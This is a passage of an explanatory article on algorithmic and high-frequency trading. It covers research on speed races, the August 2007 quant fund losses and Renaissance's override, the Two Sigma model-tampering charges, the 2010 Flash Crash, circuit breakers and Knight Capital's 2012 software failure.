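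Market makers' earnings per trade rose, because their losses to better-informed traders fell by more than the spread did. The researchers had expected competition to reduce those earnings. They suspected that only a few firms had good algorithms at first and could keep part of the gain.

The study is strong evidence that automation helped, but weaker evidence about high-frequency trading in particular. Its measure of algorithmic trading includes pension funds' execution algorithms, and automatic quotes also gave human traders more up-to-date prices.

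### Speed races

When the S&P 500 futures price jumps in Chicago, quotes for related shares and funds around the world go out of date together. Market makers race to cancel their old quotes, and other fast firms race to trade against those quotes first. They all see the same price change, so winning takes no insight into what a company is worth. But each firm must spend on microwave links and specialised hardware or lose to the others.

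Ordinary market data don't show these races because a losing message changes nothing in the order book. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the FCA, which obtained all messages, including failed ones, from nine weeks of 2015 for the shares in London's FTSE 350 index. Aquilina and colleagues found that the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

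Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in those shares. The average prize was only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winning trade was losing money one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races. They took 80% of the quotes traded in races but supplied only 42% of them, so much of their profit came from slower firms.

The researchers estimate that the races cost everyone else about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and that eliminating them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. Their worldwide figure of $5 billion a year is much rougher, because they extrapolated it from nine weeks in one market. They favour frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second and matches them together at one price, so that a lead of a few microseconds would rarely matter.

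These findings are consistent with the NYSE study, which compared automatic quotes with quotes that clerks typed. Aquilina and colleagues compared today's electronic markets with electronic markets without races. Investors could pay far less to trade than they did in 1987 and still pay about a fifth more than they would without races.

### Newer evidence

Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, trained a machine-learning model on 2009 Nasdaq data that identify HFT firms' trades, then used it to estimate two kinds of HFT in 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in HFT that supplies quotes was associated with 28% lower spreads, while the same increase in HFT that trades against other people's quotes was associated with 38% higher spreads. The link between quote-supplying HFT and lower spreads grew stronger during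 the COVID-19 crisis.

The same split appears in how much investors learn about companies before earnings announcements, measured by how far prices have already moved when the news comes out. More quote-taking HFT was associated with 18% less of this early information, and more quote-supplying HFT with 9% more. Investors have less reason to do research if faster traders can detect their orders and trade ahead of them. However, HFT firms choose which stocks to trade, and the researchers warn against treating these numbers as precise causal effects.

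Menkveld and Lucas Saru studied European stock index futures from 2013 to 2023 (Menkveld, 2026, *Do News Traders Crowd Out Value Traders?*). They estimate that fast traders reacting to news made €550,000 a day after fees, while investors trading on research made €1.64 million. The fast traders took some of the research-based investors' profit but also made the market more liquid, according to VU Amsterdam's *Fast trading crowds out investors, but improves the market* (2026). Market makers face more risk from a patient investor, who can keep trading on the same research all day, than from a news trader, whose advantage is gone after one trade. The split between the groups is approximate because Menkveld and Saru inferred it from whether exchange members were trading for themselves or for clients.

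Market rules affect which kind of HFT predominates. In mainland China, investors generally can't resell shares on the day they buy them, which makes it hard for a market maker to keep its inventory small. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*, studied mornings when congestion at the Shenzhen exchange delayed data on some stocks more than others. In stocks whose data arrived sooner, fast traders traded against more of the standing quotes, prices fluctuated more within each second, and the traders who had posted those quotes were more exposed to losses. Pricing errors in these stocks shrank only modestly.

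## August 2007 and after: when people override their models

Statistical arbitrage funds spread their money over hundreds or thousands of small bets so that the errors mostly cancel out. This stopped working in the second week of August 2007. Quantitative equity funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, although the S&P 500 rose on both days. Many were "market-neutral", meaning they owned about as much stock as they had sold short, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. The press soon reported losses for the month of between 5% and 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds in the industry.

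### A simulated fund

The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, worked out what a very simple reversal strategy would have earned in their place. Each day it trades every US stock priced between $5 and $2,000, with these weights:

weight = −(1/*N*) × (stock's return yesterday − average return yesterday)

*N* is the number of stocks. If the average stock rose 1% yesterday, the strategy sells short a stock that rose 3% and buys an equal amount of one that fell 1%. Total purchases always equal total short sales.

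The strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, before trading costs, which would have been enormous. By 2007 the average had fallen to 0.13%, as more investors traded on the same reversals. Funds typically made up for such declines by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo calculated that matching the strategy's 1998 return required leverage of almost 8:1 in 2006 and 9:1 in 2007. At 8:1, a fund with $100 million of capital owns $400 million of stock and is short another $400 million.

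| August 2007 | Return without extra borrowing | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

By Thursday's close, the leveraged version had lost a quarter of its capital. It regained most of that on Friday, and Khandani and Lo put its return for the whole week at −1.72%, an unremarkable loss. They added up the daily percentage returns, which is appropriate for a fund that kept the same dollar positions all week. A fund that reset its leverage to 8:1 every evening would have sold after each loss, had less invested on Friday, and finished the week down about 5.5%.

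### Why the funds lost together

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that somebody closed a very large quantitative portfolio in a hurry. Their best guess is that it belonged to a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy fund, which had lost money on mortgage investments in July and raised cash by selling what was easiest to sell. Closing a market-neutral portfolio means selling the stocks it owns and buying back the stocks it has shorted. The selling pushes prices down and the buying pushes them up, so the index barely moves, but other funds with similar positions lose money on both sides.

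They illustrate this with a deliberately silly strategy. Suppose many funds buy stocks with odd identification numbers and short those with even numbers. If one large fund closes its positions quickly, the others all lose money, and the loss doesn't show whether the strategy was good.

Real funds resembled each other because they tested their ideas on the same historical data, found the same patterns, and often used the same few commercial risk models. After Wednesday's losses, many cut their positions, either by choice or because they had hit their lenders' limits. Khandani and Lo call this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", because so many funds did it at once that Thursday was worse. These funds were also an important source of liquidity. Their reversal strategies bought what others were selling, so the market lost some of its usual buyers when they cut back.

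The rebound is the best evidence for this account. If the funds had lost money because of bad news about the companies they owned, prices would probably not have recovered. Losses were also larger in several groups of mid-sized companies, whose stocks offer such funds more profit than the largest and are easier to trade than the smallest. But Khandani and Lo had no records from any fund and could not tell whether the first seller was forced to sell or was being cautious.

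In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data to study trading within the day. They identified a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening of trading to 1 p.m. They also simulated a high-frequency market maker, which lost money that week but was profitable before and after. From this they inferred that market makers suddenly withdrew capital starting on 8 August.

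The funds' risk estimates had not accounted for any of this. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Moves that improbable should essentially never happen, so the sensible conclusion is that the estimates were wrong. They were based on years in which no large fund had quickly closed the same positions. When Khandani and Lo tested their strategy on data from August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, they found no sign of stress.

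### Simons overrules the system

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund was up about 50% for the year when the losses began. According to Zuckerman (2019), in *Bitter Lawsuits. Epic Meltdowns. Vicious Arguments. Jim Simons’ Renaissance Made Him Billions*, an excerpt from his book about the firm, founder Jim Simons met his senior colleagues on Wednesday. Charts on the wall showed the losses so far and the points at which the fund's banks would demand more collateral. One basket of stocks had already fallen far enough that Renaissance had to add collateral.

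Peter Brown, who helped run the stock trading, expected the sell-off to end soon and wanted to leave the system alone or even add to its positions. The system was already expanding some of them. "Trust the models — let them run," said Henry Laufer, another senior researcher. Simons wanted to sell. "Our job is to survive," he told them, adding that they could buy again later if they were wrong.

Medallion started selling on Thursday. The first batch and a later one both pushed the market down and added to the fund's losses. By then the fund had lost more than $1 billion that week, or about 20%. Some of the scientists were angrier about the interference than about the money, and one emailed Simons that he was "dead wrong". On Friday the fund's sales no longer pushed the market down, and Simons ordered a halt. By Monday morning Medallion was making money again.

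Staff later complained that the override had cost them a lot of profit, but Simons replied that he would do the same again. The fund can't have suffered much lasting harm, since *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Hedge Fund Assets* (2007) reported a return of more than 50% for the first three quarters of the year.

Brown was right that prices would recover, but that doesn't settle the argument, because Simons was worried about whether the banks would let Renaissance hold its positions until then.

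### The choice in numbers

If a fund has $100 million of its own capital and $600 million of positions, ignoring short sales for simplicity, a 3% fall in the value of those positions costs it $18 million. It now has $82 million of capital and $582 million of positions, so its leverage has risen from 6:1 to about 7:1 even though it has bought nothing. The fund can then keep its positions or sell half of them.

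| Capital left, $ million | Prices then rise 3% | Prices then fall another 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fund holds everything | 99 | 24 |
| Fund sells half | 91 | 53 |

Selling half costs about $9 million if prices recover and saves about $29 million if they fall further. If these were the only two possibilities, selling half would give the better average result whenever the chance of a further fall was above 23%. A manager could therefore think a rebound likely and still be right to sell.

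The table makes holding look better than it is, because it assumes that lenders won't force a sale. If they cap leverage at 8:1, a further fall of 1.8% would take the fund that holds everything to its limit, after which the lenders can make it sell. The fund that sold half would reach the limit only after a fall of almost 18%. The table also leaves out the cost of selling. Medallion's sales moved prices against it, and when many funds sell similar positions on the same day, each fund's sales make a further fall more likely for the rest.

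Goldman Sachs took a third option and added capital. Its Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost about 28% in a few weeks and shrunk from about $5 billion to $3.6 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *$3 billion is added to a Goldman Sachs hedge fund* (2007). On 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) announced that it and outside investors were putting in $3 billion and that it had reduced the fund's risk and leverage. Goldman argued that the market was undervaluing the fund's holdings relative to their fundamentals.

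In the example, a proportionate capital injection of about $68 million would cut leverage from about 7:1 to under 4:1 without any sales. The original investors would share any later gains and losses with the newcomers, so their stake would be worth about $92 million after the rebound and $50 million after the further fall. For them this is nearly the same as selling half, but it doesn't push prices down. It requires somebody with a lot of spare cash who trusts the model just after it has failed.

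Viniar said the injection was "not a rescue", as quoted in InvestmentNews' *Brother, can you spare a billion?* The fund gained 12% in the following week, according to InvestmentNews' *Troubled Goldman fund on upswing* (2007), and Euromoney's *AI market round up* put Goldman's three-week gain on its $2 billion at $320 million.

Funds that held all their positions throughout would have done best, as long as their credit lasted. Few firms disclosed what they did day by day, so it is difficult to name one with confidence. AQR Capital Management, a large quantitative manager in Connecticut, was at least willing to buy during the crisis. Zuckerman reports only that some traders believed a buy order from its co-founder, Clifford Asness, turned the market on Friday. A week later, Asness's fund had regained half its losses, according to Joe Nocera's column *Markets Quake, and a ‘Neutral’ Strategy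 Slips* (2007). Asness told Nocera that success earns the firm "a boatload of money" but also attracts imitators, who add to the risk.

### Later crises

Overrides after 2007 are harder to trace because funds' returns often leak to the press but their internal arguments seldom do. *Does Jim Simons Have the Zuckerman Curse?* (Celarier, 2020) reported in October 2020 that, after the pandemic crash that March, Renaissance's largest fund for outside investors was heading for its first losing year since the financial crisis. An annual loss doesn't reveal whether people intervened, or whether intervening would have helped. Quantitative funds' losses in the summer of 2025 were no more informative, because they built up gradually over several weeks and there was no obvious day to hold an emergency meeting.

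The autumn 2026 sell-off in AI shares is better documented, at least in aggregate. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* listed crowded technology positions among the causes, along with geopolitical shocks and volatile credit markets. In the first week of November, equity hedge funds cut risk at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*.

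This time, selling doesn't look like a mistake. Hedge funds lost more than 3% in the week ending 20 November, which Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* described as their worst week in over a year and a half. Funds that had cut their positions two weeks earlier presumably lost less than they otherwise would have, but the figures don't separate funds that sold from those that held.

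They also don't separate human decisions from rules. Many systematic funds now size their positions by a formula such as

position = capital × (target volatility ÷ recent volatility)

A fund with $100 million and a volatility target of 10% holds $50 million of stock when the market's volatility is 20%. If volatility doubles, the fund can hold only $25 million and sells the rest. The decision to cut risk in a crisis is already in the model, so nobody has overridden it. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reported that sharp price swings were triggering further selling by systematic strategies.

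A firm with a rule like this avoids the argument that Renaissance had in 2007, and its staff can test the rule on past data. But the rule has the same weakness as portfolio insurance, because if enough funds adopt it, their selling raises volatility, which triggers more selling.

### Evidence on discretion

Anecdotes support both overriding models and leaving them alone. Before Simons set up Medallion, he worked with the mathematician James Ax, who overrode their model in 1987 and bought interest-rate futures. That helped them avoid the crash and earn a double-digit return for the year, according to Novel Investor's notes on Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market*, which attribute the result to "instincts and luck".

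*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) is the nearest thing to systematic evidence, though it compares whole funds. It covers more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. It classes a fund as systematic if its description contains words such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model", and as discretionary otherwise. It then removes the part of each group's return that came from well-known sources, such as the general rise in share prices. "Macro" funds trade currencies, bonds and commodities as well as shares.

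| Fund type | Adjusted return per year | Volatility | Return ÷ volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic funds have slightly higher returns per unit of risk in both categories, but Harvey and colleagues regard the performance as similar. They conclude that investors' distrust of systematic funds is unjustified. At the end of 2014, such funds made up 31% of hedge funds and managed 26% of the money. Most of the researchers worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, but their conclusion is modest enough that this isn't a great worry.

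The bigger problem is that the study compares funds run mostly by people with funds run mostly by models. A fund whose founder overrides its model once a decade still counts as systematic, and its returns include whatever he gained or lost by doing so. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether managers should ever override a model.

A proper test would record every override, keep running the untouched model on paper, and compare the results. A firm could easily do this for small, frequent interventions, but it would learn much less about crises because they are so rare. In the example above, selling half is the wrong policy if the chance of a further fall is 15% and the right one if it is 30%. Five crises in a row would end in a quick rebound 44% of the time if that chance is 15%, and 17% of the time if it is 30%. A manager who had lived through five such rebounds might feel sure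 that holding was correct, but would have only weak evidence for a decision that puts the firm at risk.

This leaves a fairly narrow case for overriding a model in a crisis. Brown's forecast was better than Simons's fears, and there is little reason to think a frightened executive can generally predict prices better than the model. But people sometimes know things the model leaves out, such as how close lenders are to pulling their credit, and an override based on such knowledge is much easier to defend.

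### Changing a model in secret

Simons's colleagues knew what he was doing and could tell him he was wrong. At Two Sigma, a large quantitative manager in New York, clients lost money because a researcher could change live models without anyone noticing.

The researcher, Jian Wu, altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023, according to the SEC complaint described in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). He had told the firm that the models produced original forecasts, but the SEC alleges that his changes made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Prosecutors say that he changed the parameters after the firm had approved the models, because he wanted them to look more successful than they were. His pay for 2022 was $23 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With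 Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

Copying even a good forecast from one model to another can lead a firm to take a larger and more concentrated bet than it intended. Suppose a firm gives equal weight to three models that it believes are independent. If the third actually duplicates the first, the first model's forecast counts for two thirds of the decision. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that departed from its intended strategies. It puts the harm to certain clients at $165 million or more.

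The SEC had already acted against the firm itself in January 2025. It found that Two Sigma had known about weaknesses in its controls over the models and had failed to fix them. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the SEC's acting head of enforcement, criticized the firm for "doing nothing for years," InvestmentNews reported. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million to clients and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties.

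The remedy for this problem conflicts with what a firm needs in a crisis. Two Sigma needed controls that would stop one person from changing a live model alone, while Renaissance needed somebody who could cut positions within a day over the objections of the system's builders. A firm can have both if it lets a few named people shrink or stop a model's trading quickly and openly, but requires a second person's approval for any change to the model's forecasts. The allegations against Wu have not been tested in court. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges in September 2025, according to Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

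## 2010 and 2012: the Flash Crash and Knight Capital

In August 2007 Renaissance's executives had several days to argue whether to override their system. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes and recovered most of that within half an hour. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

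The two failures had little in common besides their speed. In 2010 most of the systems involved worked as intended, and the trouble came from how they reacted to one another. In 2012 one firm's software malfunctioned, and the rest of the market processed its orders without difficulty.

### A sale tied to volume

The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC spent almost five months reconstructing the afternoon of 6 May. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their joint report. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, worries about Greek government debt had helped push the Dow down about 2.5%. Standing orders to buy the E-mini, an electronically traded future on the S&P 500 then worth about $55,000 a contract, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

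At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the report doesn't name but which others identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares that it was keeping. It used an execution algorithm with a simple rule:

contracts to sell = 9% × contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule had no minimum price and no deadline. It also followed actual trading volume, so the company sold faster when other traders traded more. A VWAP schedule follows expected volume instead.

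Actual volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb, because it counts a contract again every time the contract changes hands. Suppose 20,000 contracts a minute trade for unrelated reasons, and each contract the company sells changes hands *k* times within the minute. The company's sales then settle at

sales per minute = 0.09 × 20,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09*k*)

With *k* = 1, this is about 2,000 contracts a minute. It rises to about 3,300 with *k* = 5 and about 6,400 with *k* = 8. With *k* = 12, sales grow without limit, even though no new investors have started buying.

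Only two single-day sales in the previous year had been as large, one of them by the same company. In that earlier sale, its staff entered some orders by hand and used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

### From 2:41 to the pause

HFT firms and other short-term traders probably bought the first of these contracts. The HFT firms built up a holding of about 3,300, close to their usual maximum. In the four minutes from 2:41, they cut it by about 2,000 and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, a third of the volume. The E-mini fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs spread the decline to the stock market by buying E-minis and selling shares against them, much as index arbitrage had in 1987.

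By 2:45 so few investors were willing to buy and hold that HFT firms were largely trading with each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The agencies' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, and Waddell & Reed still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

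At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, halted trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. If such a chain would push the E-mini outside a range of 6 index points, the software pauses the market. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place, and an auction sets the price at which trading restarts. Buyers returned during the pause, and the E-mini began to rise shortly afterwards.

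Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. After it, the algorithm sold the other 40,000 more than twice as fast, finishing by about 2:51, while prices were climbing. So the size of the order can't explain the crash by itself, and the shortage of buyers mattered at least as much.

### Shares at a penny

The worst prices for individual shares came after the futures had already begun to recover. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond set limits, so that staff could decide whether the prices were real or a data error, and whether their firms could bear the risk of carrying on. Some feared a catastrophe that they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of their stocks. Firms that usually filled small investors' orders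 from their own inventory sent most of them to the exchanges instead.

The exchanges meanwhile kept matching whatever orders arrived, including many small investors' stop orders. Some of these orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent or an offer at $100,000. Market makers posted stub quotes to satisfy a duty to quote at all times and did not expect anyone to trade at them. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, report that shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

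Such prices were rare. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel all of those trades.

The cancellations protected people who had sold at a penny, but the prospect of them had also given market makers a reason to stay away, because nobody could know during the crash what the cutoff would be. For example, a firm might have bought a $40 stock at $15 and immediately sold it at $20. The exchanges would cancel the purchase, which was 62.5% below the earlier price, but let the sale stand because it was only 50% below. The firm would then owe a share that cost $40 again, turning a $5 profit into a $20 loss.

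### Who caused the crash

The official account had many critics (Fortune, 2016), including the exchange. CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts were genuine hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling.

These percentages, like those from 1987, are shares of volume, and net selling is more revealing. Between 2:32 and the pause, investors who were reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those adding to them bought about 50,000. Without the 35,000 that Waddell & Reed sold, the sellers' total would have been about 45,000, slightly less than the buyers'. Other investors might have behaved differently without that order, but it was large enough to account for the whole imbalance, so its 9% share of volume probably understates its importance.

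Accounts also differ on how the company sold. The market data firm Nanex argued that the company's algorithm never sent orders that would trade immediately against standing bids. Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the company's trading data, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade that way.

In another paper, *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records that identify the account behind each E-mini trade. More than 15,000 accounts traded between 3 and 6 May. Among those that traded a lot but ended each day with a position close to their starting one, the researchers classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They selected these accounts using only the three days before the crash, so the method did not guarantee that the traders' positions would stay small on 6 May.

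The high-frequency trading (HFT) accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, roughly a twentieth of what Waddell & Reed was selling. Their trading pattern did not change when prices collapsed. On ordinary days they tended to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, as traders who win speed races do. Slower market makers normally bought as the price fell. Those market makers changed their pattern during the crash, although they kept what they had bought until after the trading pause.

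HFT firms therefore probably didn't start the crash, and it would be unfair to say that they stopped trading during it. They traded as they did every day, which didn't help absorb a sale of this size and made the last part of the fall steeper. However, the records contain only completed trades, so they can't show how many quotes these firms withdrew.

For the same reason, they don't mention Navinder Sarao. In April 2015 US authorities charged Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He had placed large sell orders a little above the market price, and on the day of the crash he modified them thousands of times before cancelling them. In an affidavit for the CFTC, Terrence Hendershott, who had earlier studied the NYSE's automatic quotes, suggested that the resulting imbalance between sell and buy orders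 might have contributed to the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues tested this idea using data on every change to the E-mini's order book, down to ten price levels on each side. In the hour before the crash, they found a growing surplus of sell orders far from the market price, which fits the allegations. But on the days they studied, such surpluses had almost no relation to the price changes that followed. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that the agencies' original explanation was consistent with the data. They couldn't rule out that some firm's algorithm stopped buying because it detected this kind of surplus.

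In 2016 Sarao admitted that he had manipulated the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC (2016). A court ordered him to pay a penalty of $25.7 million and to give up $12.9 million in gains, according to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he helped prosecutors find other cheats. His admission doesn't settle whether he caused the crash, since a trader can move a price illegally without setting off a crash ten minutes later. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

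The reason for the recovery is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, reached the public data feed later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, these reports were labelled as late, and prices started to recover right afterwards. Traders may have stopped buying because their data made no sense and returned when it did. But the relabelling came shortly after CME's pause, so the timing can't show whether the pause or the relabelling prompted the recovery. The agencies' staff did not think that data delays were the main cause of the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues called their hypothesis tenuous.

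### Circuit breakers

CME's pause stopped all trading in the E-mini at once, so nobody could sell at an absurd price while buyers were thinking. Market makers in shares instead paused one by one while the exchanges stayed open, which left other people's sell orders to trade against stub quotes. Much of the regulation that followed tried to make pauses in share trading more like CME's.

US exchanges had introduced market-wide circuit breakers in October 1988, following the Brady Commission's recommendation. They at first set the triggers in points on the Dow. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. As share prices rose, a fall of a given number of points became a smaller percentage, and in October 1997 a fall of about 7% was enough to close the market early. The exchanges then switched to percentages, with the lowest trigger at 10%. On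 6 May 2010 the main indices were down between 9% and 10% at their worst, so no market-wide breaker was triggered.

The SEC's staff and the exchanges quickly added a circuit breaker for individual shares. From June 2010, if an S&P 500 company's share price moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange paused trading in it for five minutes. In September the SEC extended this to about 1,000 large companies and some funds. The fix was crude because the pause began only after at least one trade at a bad price. The SEC also banned stub quotes later that year.

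Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced the single-stock breaker from April 2013, blocks the bad trade itself. For most large companies the permitted range during the main part of the day was

reference price ± 5%

where the reference price is the average over the previous five minutes of trading. Smaller companies and very cheap shares had wider ranges. If a stock's reference price is $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. When sellers are offering shares at $38 and the market doesn't move away from that limit within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. A price can still fall a long way on genuine bad news, because the reference price follows it down, but it has to do so in steps. Accenture could not have traded at a cent.

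The exchanges reset the market-wide breakers at the same time. The new triggers were falls in the S&P 500 of 7%, 13% and 20%. The first two each stop trading for 15 minutes unless it is late in the day, and the third closes the market until the next morning. The 7% trigger would have stopped trading on 6 May 2010. It was first used in March 2020, when it stopped trading on four days.

A known danger of such rules is that traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it. The rules also don't stop a firm from trading by mistake at roughly normal prices, which is most of what Knight did.

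### Old code on one server

The fullest account of Knight's failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. On 1 August 2012 the NYSE was due to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had to change its order router, SMARS, so its customers could take part. SMARS received large "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent orders.

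For the new code, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. The flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Reusing the flag would have been safe if Knight had deleted Power Peg from every server, as planned.

Power Peg had also become dangerous since Knight last used it. Originally, a counter added up the shares already bought or sold and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. A parent order for 1,000 shares, split into child orders of 100, should produce ten trades, but without a working counter Power Peg would keep sending child orders until somebody intervened.

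Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. One of its technicians failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Orders for pre-market trading reached SMARS at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, and before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Anyone who did would also have needed to recognise Power Peg as the name of a function that the firm had abandoned nine years earlier.

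After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of about 19,000 trades per order. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

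Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working and went back to the previous version, a standard and usually sensible response to a bad software release. The previous version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that switched it on, so all of the servers could now malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

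### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Knight checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS, and the 212 customer orders passed because they were valid. It had no adequate check on the orders leaving SMARS. Comparing the number of shares going in with the number coming out would have exposed the problem almost immediately. One price limit applied to child orders, but it allowed prices up to 9.5% away from the market and did not cover orders that customers had sent before the opening, including these 212.

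The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies that it hadn't meant to buy, and was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. New positions averaged about $2.5 million per second over 45 minutes, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second or so.

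Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in the account on a monitoring tool called PMON. The tool displayed positions but not their limits, which the viewer had to know, and it sent no automatic warnings about the firm's exposure. When volume was high, it also lagged and gave inaccurate figures. Several of Knight's systems normally put positions into the same account, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Netting the purchases against the short sales would have understated the firm's exposure, because they differed by only about $350 million.

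One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached limits on profit and loss. Knight had not given its router a similar stop, probably because a router only carries out other people's decisions and so seems less risky than a system that chooses what to buy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its staff tried to understand the fault first. Disconnecting SMARS would have been costly, as it normally handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares and customers were relying on it. But the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction, and an outage would very likely have cost less. CME's pause in 2010 had worked within seconds partly because the exchange had chosen the trigger in advance, so nobody needed to know why prices were falling.

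The firm had had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to produce real quotes on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certificate required by the SEC's new market access rule, believing that the firm's controls complied. Because of a drafting error he didn't notice, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

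In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under that rule. Knight's losses had already left it with serious problems meeting the capital requirements for brokers, and within days of the malfunction a group of investors had invested $400 million in exchange for most of the company. One of them, the high-frequency trading firm GETCO, merged with Knight in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. Virtu Financial, another high-frequency trading firm, bought KCG in 2017.

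## After Knight: the controls on firms that trade by algorithm

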